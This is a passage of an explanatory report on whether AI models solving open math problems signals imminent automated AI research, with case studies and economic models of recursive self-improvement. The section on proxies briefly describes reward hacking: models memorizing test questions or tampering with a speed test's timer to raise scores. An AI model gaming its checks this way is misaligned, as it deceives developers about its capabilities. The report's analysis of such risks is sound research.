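# AI solutions to open problems as evidence that automated AI research is near

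## What automating AI research would take, and why solved problems might bear on it

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that improve AI systems, with little or no human direction. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. He had found the proof working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and it started a public argument about how near automated AI research is. Commentators mostly agreed that the proof was an astonishing achievement but disagreed about what it was evidence of. Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that perhaps it meant dangerously capable AI was close, or that perhaps the kind of intelligence that proves such theorems does not reach far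 beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. He connected the question to a dispute about whether current models can speed up AI progress, and added that nobody knows.

### Open problems, checkers and Lean

An open problem is a precisely stated question that specialists have tried and failed to answer. The Riemann hypothesis was one for 167 years, but most are far less famous. The research group Epoch AI collected open problems to test AI systems on, and asked the mathematicians who contributed them how hard people had tried to solve them. According to its *FrontierMath*, they estimated that two to four mathematicians had seriously attempted some problems and 50 to 100 had attempted others. They guessed that the ablest specialist would need anywhere from a week to ten years, depending on the problem, for an even chance of success. Such problems appeal to people who test AI because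 no solution can have leaked into a model's training data, as *OEIS Open* (2026) notes of its own collection of unproved conjectures. A model therefore can't produce a correct answer by recall alone, although a forgotten paper may already contain most of the argument.

A checker is any procedure for deciding whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker, a test suite for software or a measured score. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (28 is 5 plus 23). If someone proposes a counterexample of moderate size, a short program can try every way of splitting it in two and test whether both parts are prime. This check is quick, but finding a counterexample might be very hard or impossible. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) uses the term generator-verifier gap for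 this difference in effort between producing an answer and checking it.

The Goldbach program can confirm a counterexample, but it can't prove the conjecture, no matter how many even numbers it splits into two primes. Epoch AI's whole collection is limited in a similar way, because it includes only problems whose answers a program can test. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that this tilts the collection toward concrete objects and algorithms, excludes many important questions, and may favor the kind of mathematics that suits AI.

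Lean gets around much of that restriction. It is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, so it can handle statements about infinitely many numbers. One example on Lean's website is the theorem that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. The proof multiplies together all the numbers from 1 to n, adds 1, and takes a prime factor p of the result. If p were no larger than n, it would divide the product, and since it also divides the product plus 1, it would have to divide 1, which no prime does. So p is larger than n. A mathematician writes this argument as code in Lean, and a small trusted program called the kernel accepts the theorem only if every step follows. People who want more assurance export the proof and run it through other checkers as well, because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the rest (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

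New proofs in Lean can build on its shared library, Mathlib, which holds over two million lines of checked mathematics and covers most of an undergraduate degree, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Taylor, a mathematician with little programming experience, now has language models write the Lean code for his own papers.

A passing check guarantees only the statement that someone typed in. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code looks right but is false, because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Such mistakes are harder to spot when the statement itself depends on thousands of lines of new definitions. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean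 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, ran the proof through several independent checkers, and certified it as correct. The truth of the theorem is therefore not in dispute, but the check does not establish who had the ideas, whether the proof explains anything, or whether the question deserved the effort.

### The stages of AI research

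*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives a good account of what AI researchers do day to day. It reports the findings of a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The report uses "automated AI R&D" loosely, for any use of AI that speeds up the work, and "full automation" for the case in which AI systems drive the entire process. Automated AI research in the strict sense is close to full automation. It requires research autonomy, which is the ability to choose a question, plan the work, notice failure, change course and judge when the answer is good enough, all without human help.

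Toner and colleagues divide the work of AI research between the two main jobs in an AI company. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build the datasets and simulated environments on which models train. Their workshop report also ranks the tasks, roughly from easiest to hardest: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. As of January 2026, they knew of no benchmark for ideation or for strategy and leadership, and they warned that evidence about these two categories might arrive only shortly before full automation.

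That gap helps explain why people look to mathematics. Solving an open problem takes ideas, and there is a way to check whether they worked, so it resembles a gradable test of the higher-level stages of AI research. The resemblance is closer for some stages than for others.

| Stage | In AI research | In solving an open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Decide which weakness or training idea is worth months of work | Left out when a person supplies the problem |
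| Forming hypotheses | Guess what change would improve a model, and why | Exercised: the solver must guess intermediate claims and lines of attack |
| Designing experiments | Find a small, affordable test whose result will hold at full scale | Mostly left out, though trial calculations play a similar part |
| Engineering | Write, debug and speed up large bodies of code | Partly exercised, in search programs and long Lean proofs |
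| Running experiments | Divide scarce chips among rival experiments, some of them lasting weeks | Mostly left out: checking a step costs far less than training a model |
| Interpreting results | Tell a real gain from chance, a bug or a faulty measure | Mostly left out: a checker returns a clear yes or no |
| Deciding what to do next | Continue, abandon or redirect the work, with no agreed finishing line | Partly exercised: the solver drops failed approaches, but the problem fixes the finishing line |

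Experimental results in AI research can be hard to interpret. Training the same model twice from different random starting points produces different test scores, so a one-point improvement may be due to chance. A real improvement in a small model can also vanish in a large one, and the researcher may not be able to afford the large run needed to check. Much of what people in the field call research taste or judgment (skill at choosing questions, experiments and standards of evidence) consists of guessing well under these conditions. Mathematicians also need taste to pick a promising approach, but once they have a valid proof, they don't need to check whether it holds at a larger scale.

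The right-hand column also assumes that the AI system did the solving. If a person contributed the strategy, the result exercises fewer of the system's abilities, so two equally famous solved problems can differ a great deal as evidence of research autonomy. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. Before the run of famous results, Epoch AI wrote that it would discount solutions from such partnerships, but discount them less when the AI system did more of the conceptual work. It planned a similar discount for cases where a company uses a supercomputer-month of computing on a search and so needs less mathematical insight.

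### What depends on the answer

AI research is unusual among the sciences because the systems it produces can do further AI research. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", as machines designed better machines. Some AI companies now plan to bring about a version of this. Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

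Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed widely about what would follow. In the most dramatic scenario, AI systems take over a growing share of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next and removes whatever bottleneck comes up, so a productivity gain of perhaps 20% becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. A second group expected the same growing automation to stall, since each advance might take more computing power and effort than the last one had freed up. Others thought human researchers would keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do, so people would remain central even if progress were very fast.

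The remaining picture rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a process. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster and the rest stays the same speed, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. For example, if AI speeds up four fifths of AI research a hundredfold, research as a whole becomes about 4.8 times faster, and speeding up those four fifths even more can't make it more than 5 times faster. So it matters which stages of research a solved problem exercises. Even if AI were superhuman at forming hypotheses and writing code, progress would still be limited by how fast experiments can be run and interpreted. The formula assumes that the slow part stays the same size, but people who expect an explosion think better AI would soon shrink it, for instance by finding ways to learn more from fewer experiments.

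Workshop participants also disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were, but broadly agreed that they were possible and justified preparation. Toner and colleagues worry that as AI did more of the research, people would understand and control less of it and have less time to react to what it produced. Much could happen inside a company before outsiders noticed. For that reason, several companies have written automated AI research into their safety policies as a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. A company might take on the burden of those safeguards early if it reads too much into mathematical results, or cross the threshold without noticing if it reads too little into them.

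### The broad reading and the narrow reading

On the broad reading, an AI system that solves problems which defeated experts has general research ability, and that ability will soon extend to AI research. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, by the mathematician Häggström (2026), argues that AI systems may be able to start a spiral of self-improvement within months. It argues that mathematical ability has much in common with competence at AI research, as do software engineering and cybersecurity, where AI also advanced sharply over the previous year. These skills do overlap, but in mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, a computer can check whether a proof compiles, a program passes its tests or a break-in works. We would also expect AI to advance in all three fields together if it were improving mainly at work that a computer can grade.

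Supporters of the broad reading also point out that skeptics chose this test themselves. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI solved the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. He has little patience for people who now pick a new test each time AI passes the old one. The skeptics' earlier views make the result harder to dismiss, but those views were guesses made before anyone knew how AI would come to solve such problems, and a guess about which feat would require general intelligence can be wrong.

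On the narrow reading, solved problems show skill at search and verification on well-posed questions, and little else. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that the pair relied on Lean and Mathlib, resources that most fields lack. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which had little effect outside chess. The astrophysicist Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, likewise sees mathematics as a domain of formal rules, close to chess, whereas most science depends on experiments in a messy physical world. This objection is stronger against AI "solving physics" than against automated AI research, whose experiments run on computers and produce numerical results. Chess also does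 not require players to invent new concepts. Epoch AI judged in July 2026, in its overview of the open-problems benchmark, that AI's best mathematical results had so far applied known techniques, and that building new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step further.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate for AI safety. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, which he thinks includes making better AI. For his argument, it would be enough for the same kind of training to work on AI research, even if mathematical talent itself did not carry over. Someone who accepts that AI's skill is confined to checkable tasks, whose results a checker can grade easily and reliably, could therefore share his alarm, so his argument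 does not fit neatly under either reading.

New evidence may not settle the matter quickly. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain away observations that seemed to favor the other side. Someone who expects a plateau can accept every theorem AI has proved and reply that the tasks AI has mastered are unusually easy to specify and grade. To answer Yudkowsky, that reply has to hold for AI research in particular, where the evidence is mixed. A computer can measure how fast a program runs, or how well a model predicts text, thousands of times a day. No comparable measurement exists for whether a research direction will still look worthwhile after it has taken six months and a large share of a company's chips.

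## Theory: when skill at checkable problems carries over to AI research

### Training and searching with a checker

A checker helps an AI system both while engineers train the model and when the finished model works on a problem. In the training method, called reinforcement learning, engineers collect problems for which they have a checker and let the model write many attempts at each one. The checker marks every attempt, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the kinds of steps found in successful attempts more likely. Over many thousands of problems, the model gets better at reaching right answers without being shown how. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that anyone who can check solutions to a task can build a training environment for it. People can sometimes do the hard part of the checking in advance,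 by writing an answer key for a competition problem or good tests for a program, which makes each attempt easy to grade.

An open problem has no answer key, but a checker such as Lean can still decide whether a proposed proof works. When Lean rejects an attempt, it reports where the proof fails, and the model repairs that step or starts again. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work for long periods. It can run thousands of attempts in parallel and keep those that pass. People often do some of the filtering too. In a case from August 2026 described by Anthropic, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a different new result along the way. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the argument while Claude and another employee wrote it out in Lean, where it passed.

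In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is short for software engineering), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in the spring of 2026 that his earlier expectations had not properly allowed for easy checking to help both during training and while the AI works on a task. In his experience, AI systems do far better on tasks they can check for themselves as they work than on tasks that only the developer can grade during training. Tasks that only the developer can grade seem to be only somewhat easier for them than tasks that are hard for anyone to grade. If that is right, much of the ability AI systems show in mathematics depends on having a checker available and would not carry over to work without one.

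Suppose, as an idealization, that a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, independently of its other tries. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p = 0.001 and k = 3,000, that chance is about 95%, even though the model fails 999 times out of 1,000. Anyone who saw only the finished proof couldn't tell this model from one that succeeds on its first try.

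Real tries are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. An average success rate can also hide large differences between problems. If a model has a 0.1 chance per try on one problem in 100 and no chance on the other 99, its average success rate is again 0.001, but 3,000 tries at each problem would solve about 1% of them instead of 95%. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying in the summer of 2026 that the company had tried other major problems without success, but had not spent much on each. More spending would eventually solve the problems where p is tiny but would be wasted where p is zero, and a string of failures doesn't show which kind a problem is.

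Someone or something also has to recognize the rare success. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that repeated sampling produced correct answers to problems that models solved 1% of the time or less, but that simple ways of choosing among the answers often missed them. Majority voting, for instance, picks the most common answer, so it misses a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand tries.

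### Mistaken checkers and expensive tries

Suppose now that the checker passes every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. Among all tries, a fraction p are right and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore p / (p + (1 − p)f). If p is still 0.001 and, again as an illustration, f is 0.01, the checker rejects 99 out of 100 wrong answers, but only about 9% of the answers it accepts are right. In 3,000 tries, we would expect it to accept 3 right answers and about 30 wrong ones. More tries would increase both numbers without changing the expected proportion.

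Harder problems make this worse, because right answers get rarer while the checker's mistakes stay as common. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a version of this for mathematical training problems: when the first accepted answer takes many tries, the expected share of false acceptances rises with the number of tries. Human experts who regraded a sample of accepted answers for the paper found the same pattern, while language models acting as judges underestimated the errors. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) weighs the harm of wrong answers against the benefit of right ones. In its model, additional tries stop being useful very early, and if the harm of a wrong answer is ten times the benefit of a right one, it is best not to try at all.

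Lean avoids this problem because its f is very close to zero. With p = 0.001, a checker would have to pass fewer than about one in 9,000 wrong answers for 90% of the answers it accepts to be right. Scores from AI experiments are nowhere near that reliable. For example, if researchers test 3,000 changes to a model, none of which has any effect, and the test score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the 3,000 will look about 3.5 points better than no change by luck alone.

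A second test is a partial remedy, and it adds little work because researchers need to run it only on the 33 or so candidates that passed the first. If it also passes 1% of wrong answers but makes unrelated mistakes, it would raise the share of right answers from 9% to 91%. Repeating a promising experiment from a new random starting point is a test of this kind. It filters out lucky successes, but if the benchmark is flawed, every repetition will produce the same wrong result.

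Cost matters as much as accuracy. If one try at a proof costs $1, then 3,000 tries cost $3,000. If one try at improving an AI system requires a $10,000 training run, the same search costs $30 million. These prices are also illustrative, since an ambitious attempt at a proof can cost far more than $1 and testing a faster piece of code can cost far less than $10,000. Raising p, the chance that a try works, reduces the total. A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten needs only 29 tries for a 95% chance of success, which would cost $290,000. In these terms, research judgment is largely a matter of having a high p, and it matters much more when tries are expensive than when they are nearly free. Greenblatt similarly argues that an AI system could use expensive resources more efficiently than the best human experts only if its research taste matched or exceeded theirs.

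### Why the skill might carry over

Yudkowsky argues that the method behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything testable, including AI research. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, so the stockpile isn't immediately deadly, but the same production line might reach that level. The analogy fits only if more of the same process can also handle the rest of AI research.

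He also responds to the suspicion that the famous problems AI had solved earlier happened to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so nobody chose it after the fact. This is a good reply to the objection that the problems were selected from within mathematics, but not to the objection that mathematics as a whole suits AI, because a problem named in advance still has a solution that can be checked.

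The argument's first step, that the method is general, looks sound. Neither reinforcement learning nor repeated search depends on anything peculiar to mathematics, and both already work for software. The second step, that AI research can be definitively tested, is true of much of it, such as speeding up code or lowering training loss (a number that measures how badly a model predicts text). Researchers have long made progress on such measures. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. An AI system could work for months on reducing the training needed without anyone having to judge its ideas.

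More skills can also become checkable. If researchers complain that a model gives up too early on long tasks, someone can write a benchmark for persistence, and developers can then work on improving the model's score. AI systems can write many such tests themselves. Greenblatt adds that much current progress comes from fairly uninspired research, so even AI systems with mediocre taste might speed up progress a lot if they worked like very fast engineers.

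### Where AI research resists checking

Experiments on small models take the least compute, but their results can be a poor guide to large models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho discusses a comparison between the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. A naive extrapolation to 10²³ operations gives more than 20,000 times. An AI system searching for better designs on small models would have noticed the transformer but badly underestimated its advantage in large ones. Nearly all of the measured gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale, while the changes that small experiments can measure accurately added very little.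 Ho warns that this rests mostly on a single paper, which extrapolates over five orders of magnitude.

Larger experiments need chips that are already in short supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments used the rest. If an AI system proposed ten times as many experiments, most of them would have to wait for chips. The search for proofs doesn't run into this shortage until it becomes enormous.

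Another difficulty is that AI researchers mostly measure proxies, such as a benchmark score that stands in for usefulness. Training a model against a proxy rewards whatever raises the score, including memorizing test questions or tampering with the timer on a speed test. The error rate f then rises from 1% as the search gets stronger, because a stronger search finds more of the checker's weak spots. Benchmarks tend to have many more weak spots than Lean's small kernel, which has few.

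Some stages of research lack even a proxy that an agent could game. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can't learn to form a good set of hypotheses, or to recognize that an approach has failed and they should start over, by optimizing a score. These steps would require research judgment, which Greenblatt suspects transfers poorly. He thinks models acquire it either from the general text they are first trained on or from reinforcement learning in the particular field, and that it improves more slowly than their other abilities. A model trained to recognize promising lemmas might then have no special ability to recognize promising experiments. This is one person's impression from working with the models, but if it is right, a high p in mathematics would be little evidence about p elsewhere.

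### Whether new ideas change the picture

Greenblatt wrote his post because AI systems had become startlingly good at software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need no new ideas, meaning ideas that aren't already on the internet. A typical example is writing a replacement for an existing program. The AI system writes a large set of tests and keeps fixing whatever fails. It can recover from most of its bad decisions because the tests expose them. Greenblatt measured this ability by time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) at which an AI system succeeds half the time. He put the horizon for these tasks between a month and several years, around 20 times longer than for the tasks used by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities.

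Most AI research falls outside the class of checkable tasks. Greenblatt includes writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification, and testing prompts or scaffolds against a cheap benchmark. He leaves out many ways of optimizing a full-scale training run, because only expensive experiments can show whether the faster version still trains the model properly. He therefore expected excellence at checkable tasks alone to give AI research a moderate boost before companies hit some other limit. Still, this excellence was one reason he almost doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028. His scaffold made months of progress on ordinary software but only about a week's progress on a checkable AI research task where people had already found the easy gains, because it was bad at finding ideas and choosing between them.

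Open problems don't seem to belong in his class. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Early that year another mathematician, Daniel Litt, told Epoch AI that models had not really succeeded on problems that require creativity. The November proof makes it hard to believe that this is a lasting limit. Alpöge says he supplied the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude supplied many of the steps that amazed him, including one that he thought would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

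AI systems therefore now do well on some problems outside Greenblatt's class. In mathematics, at least, cheap checking now seems to be enough even when the solution requires ideas that nobody had published. (New combinations of known techniques count as new ideas here, because excluding them would also exclude a good deal of human research.) The other half of his definition, that solutions be cheap to check, holds up better, because most AI research is still expensive to check. Cheap checking also makes new ideas easier to find. A model that has a good idea once in 1,000 tries is useful if each try costs a dollar to check, but the same model would seem to lack good ideas in a laboratory that had to spend $10,000 testing each suggestion.

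Greenblatt also thought that AI research could speed up massively if AI became far better than humans at all software tasks that are easy to verify, including those that need ideas. For example, AI might find improvements through very small experiments. The mathematical results are a step toward that broader ability, so someone who accepts his framework should worry more about them than about further success at copying software. How much more depends on whether discoveries from small experiments still work at larger scales, and Ho's evidence gives reason to doubt that they do.

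### How much speed partial automation gives

Suppose AI takes over the checkable part of AI research and people do the rest at their old pace. If *s* is the share of the work that AI takes over and *a* is how many times faster AI does it, Amdahl's law gives a total speedup of 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*a*). With *a* = 100, research becomes about 2.5 times faster if *s* = 0.6 and about 9 times faster if *s* = 0.9 (all values invented for illustration). AI solutions to open problems are mostly evidence that *a* can be very large for some kinds of work, but the total speedup depends much more on *s*.

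The formula treats research as a fixed list of tasks that people and AI must work through in turn, so no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Changing that assumption can greatly raise or lower the estimated speedup. If a company's chips are busy around the clock and every improvement needs its own experiment, faster coding doesn't speed up research at all, so the speedup is 1. If work that AI speeds up can replace some of the slower work, the speedup may be far more than 2.5 times. For example, an AI system with time to spare could analyze old results more thoroughly or replace one large experiment with several small ones. Economists often describe this sort of partial replacement with the Cobb–Douglas formula, which here gives a speedup of a^s, or about 16 times for s = 0.6 and about 63 times for s = 0.9.

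Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labor and computing power can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies run experiments on the question, or at least ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

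Amdahl's law also leaves out the feedback from better AI to faster research. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists affiliated with the Elasticity Institute, model when this feedback can keep progress accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. In one of their models, the efficiency of AI training, A, depends on two parts, and AI can improve only the second. If the compute needed for the two parts adds up, then 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. When both parts start at 1, A is 0.5. A hundredfold improvement in the second part raises A to 0.99, almost doubling it. AI progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the first part too. The economists expect the biggest gains where results are easy to verify, as in running finished models more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

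Another of their models separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at improving its own training while its usefulness for most other work lagged behind. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this division is a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration could extend to easily verified work in general, including many parts of mathematics, and is more likely in the near term than a broad one. We would expect a wave of solved open problems in that scenario, but we would also expect one if the feedback loop were still weak, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, wouldn't make any model cheaper to train.

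The economists judge the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities: how much algorithms improve as research effort grows, how much research effort a more capable model adds, and how much capability better algorithms add. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. They put the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and the company's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. The economists think the fourfold figure is very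 likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been increasing.

The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms and data cut the computing needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the observed 9%. The threshold would go back up if research effort has also grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. This is quite possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a summary for METR (2026), two of the economists list several ways in which an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data and computing power. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming,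 and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

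## Case reports: how individual open problems were solved

A finished proof doesn't show how much of the research the AI did. The best evidence on that comes from accounts of individual cases, in which the people involved describe how the work went. Five questions make these accounts easier to compare: who chose the problem, who supplied the route to the solution, how much time, money and how many agents it took, how people checked the answer, and what the AI did that nobody told it to do. (An agent is a running copy of a model that can use tools and take many steps by itself.)

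### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a row, spaced 1 apart, give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n. If neighboring grid points are instead 1/5 apart, each point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance exactly 1, four along the grid lines and eight in diagonal directions (because 3² + 4² = 5²). That makes about 6n pairs. By choosing the spacing carefully, Erdős got totals that grow slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every fixed ε > 0, the largest possible number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is big enough. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and raised the prize to $500 around 1995, according to Smithsonian Magazine's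 *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years*.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements that beat n^(1+ε) for some fixed ε above zero, which is enough to refute it. The Princeton number theorist Will Sawin then showed that ε can be larger than 0.014. The gain is small for any number of points that a person could draw, since n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹.

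People had posed the question long before, but the model seems to have found the route by itself. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, at the time called the result the only interesting one that AI had produced autonomously. A column for the Mathematical Association of America credits the AI with assuming that Erdős was wrong and working hard to apply known approaches until one gave a counterexample. It adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in *Transformation*, a weekly Quanta Magazine column, said that the model drew on some highly non-trivial mathematics by people, but thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

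Experts read the argument, and Sawin understood it well enough to strengthen it, which is a more demanding test than looking for errors. The case is good evidence that a model can work from question to answer without human guidance. The attempt to refute Erdős's conjecture may only reflect how little risk it involved, rather than research judgment. A mathematician risks a career by spending two years trying to refute a conjecture that most colleagues believe, whereas a company can have a model try both to prove and to refute it. AI research also has discarded ideas that might be worth another try, although each retrial requires a training run.

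### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out motion) and f any outside force. One of the Millennium Problems asks whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether the speed can grow without bound in finite time. Mathematicians call the second possibility a blowup. The official wording has four versions: anyone who proves A or B shows that flows stay smooth, and anyone who proves C or D shows that they can break down.

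OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes its staff's work in unusual detail. On September 1, 2026, they heard rumors that someone had resolved two Millennium Problems. They had been training a new model since August 28 and were struck by its results, so they set it to work on all the open Millennium Problems and a few others. Some groups of agents received versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others received versions C and D. The staff also assigned some easier problems, including the same blowup question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (ν = 0). Nearly 100 agents settled that question in about 50 hours by finding a blowup without any outside force, which surprised the staff.

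The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium Problems and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further trained version of the model. On September 5, 88 hours after the launch, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof of version C. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until it is long and thin, speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

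OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) on this problem. The 88-hour duration understates how much work the proof took. If 10,000 agents had worked for all 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years for one person. The true figure must be lower because many agents joined late, and an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's.

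Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions fit. OpenAI's account mentions no idea for the proof itself that came from its staff. The staff managed the work. They picked the problems, set an easier one as a stepping stone, noticed which effort was going well and moved computing power to it. In AI research, the corresponding decisions are how to divide scarce chips and what to do next, which solving an open problem usually tests least. Some of these decisions look easy to automate, since "put more agents where there is progress" is a simple rule, and Codex already pooled insights. But nobody has shown from this case that the agents would have made the same decisions.

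Human mathematicians had also done earlier work on using the force f to produce blowup. Most experts leave f out of the equations because they assume it makes no difference to blowup. Scientific American traces the idea of using it to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Alpöge took up their approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement, with the help of language models. On August 15 the two proved blowup for the Euler equations with a force. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have known the earlier published work on forcing.

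The rumor that started OpenAI's effort turned out to concern Alpöge and Buckmaster, who at that point had solved the forced Euler problem and not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the two Euler results differ. It also says it can't rule out, though it thinks it unlikely, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The dispute over credit matters here because it bears on how much the system found by itself. Even a wrong rumor can help, since it tells a company that a problem may be worth millions of dollars of computing. (In November, as Williams reports, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes solution of their own.)

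### The Riemann hypothesis

In this case, one person with deep knowledge of the problem, Alpöge, worked with the model. He had chosen the problem long before Claude existed. He writes in the letter that accompanied his proof that as a student he secretly planned to take on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and so tried to become familiar with every tool he might need.

His letter is also the main source on who supplied the approach. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, due to Stepanov, bounds the number of points on a curve by building a function that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros. If each zero has multiplicity 3, meaning that the first two derivatives are also zero there, it has at most 4, so higher multiplicity gives a tighter bound. But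 whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it is hard to find anything like multiplicity for them.

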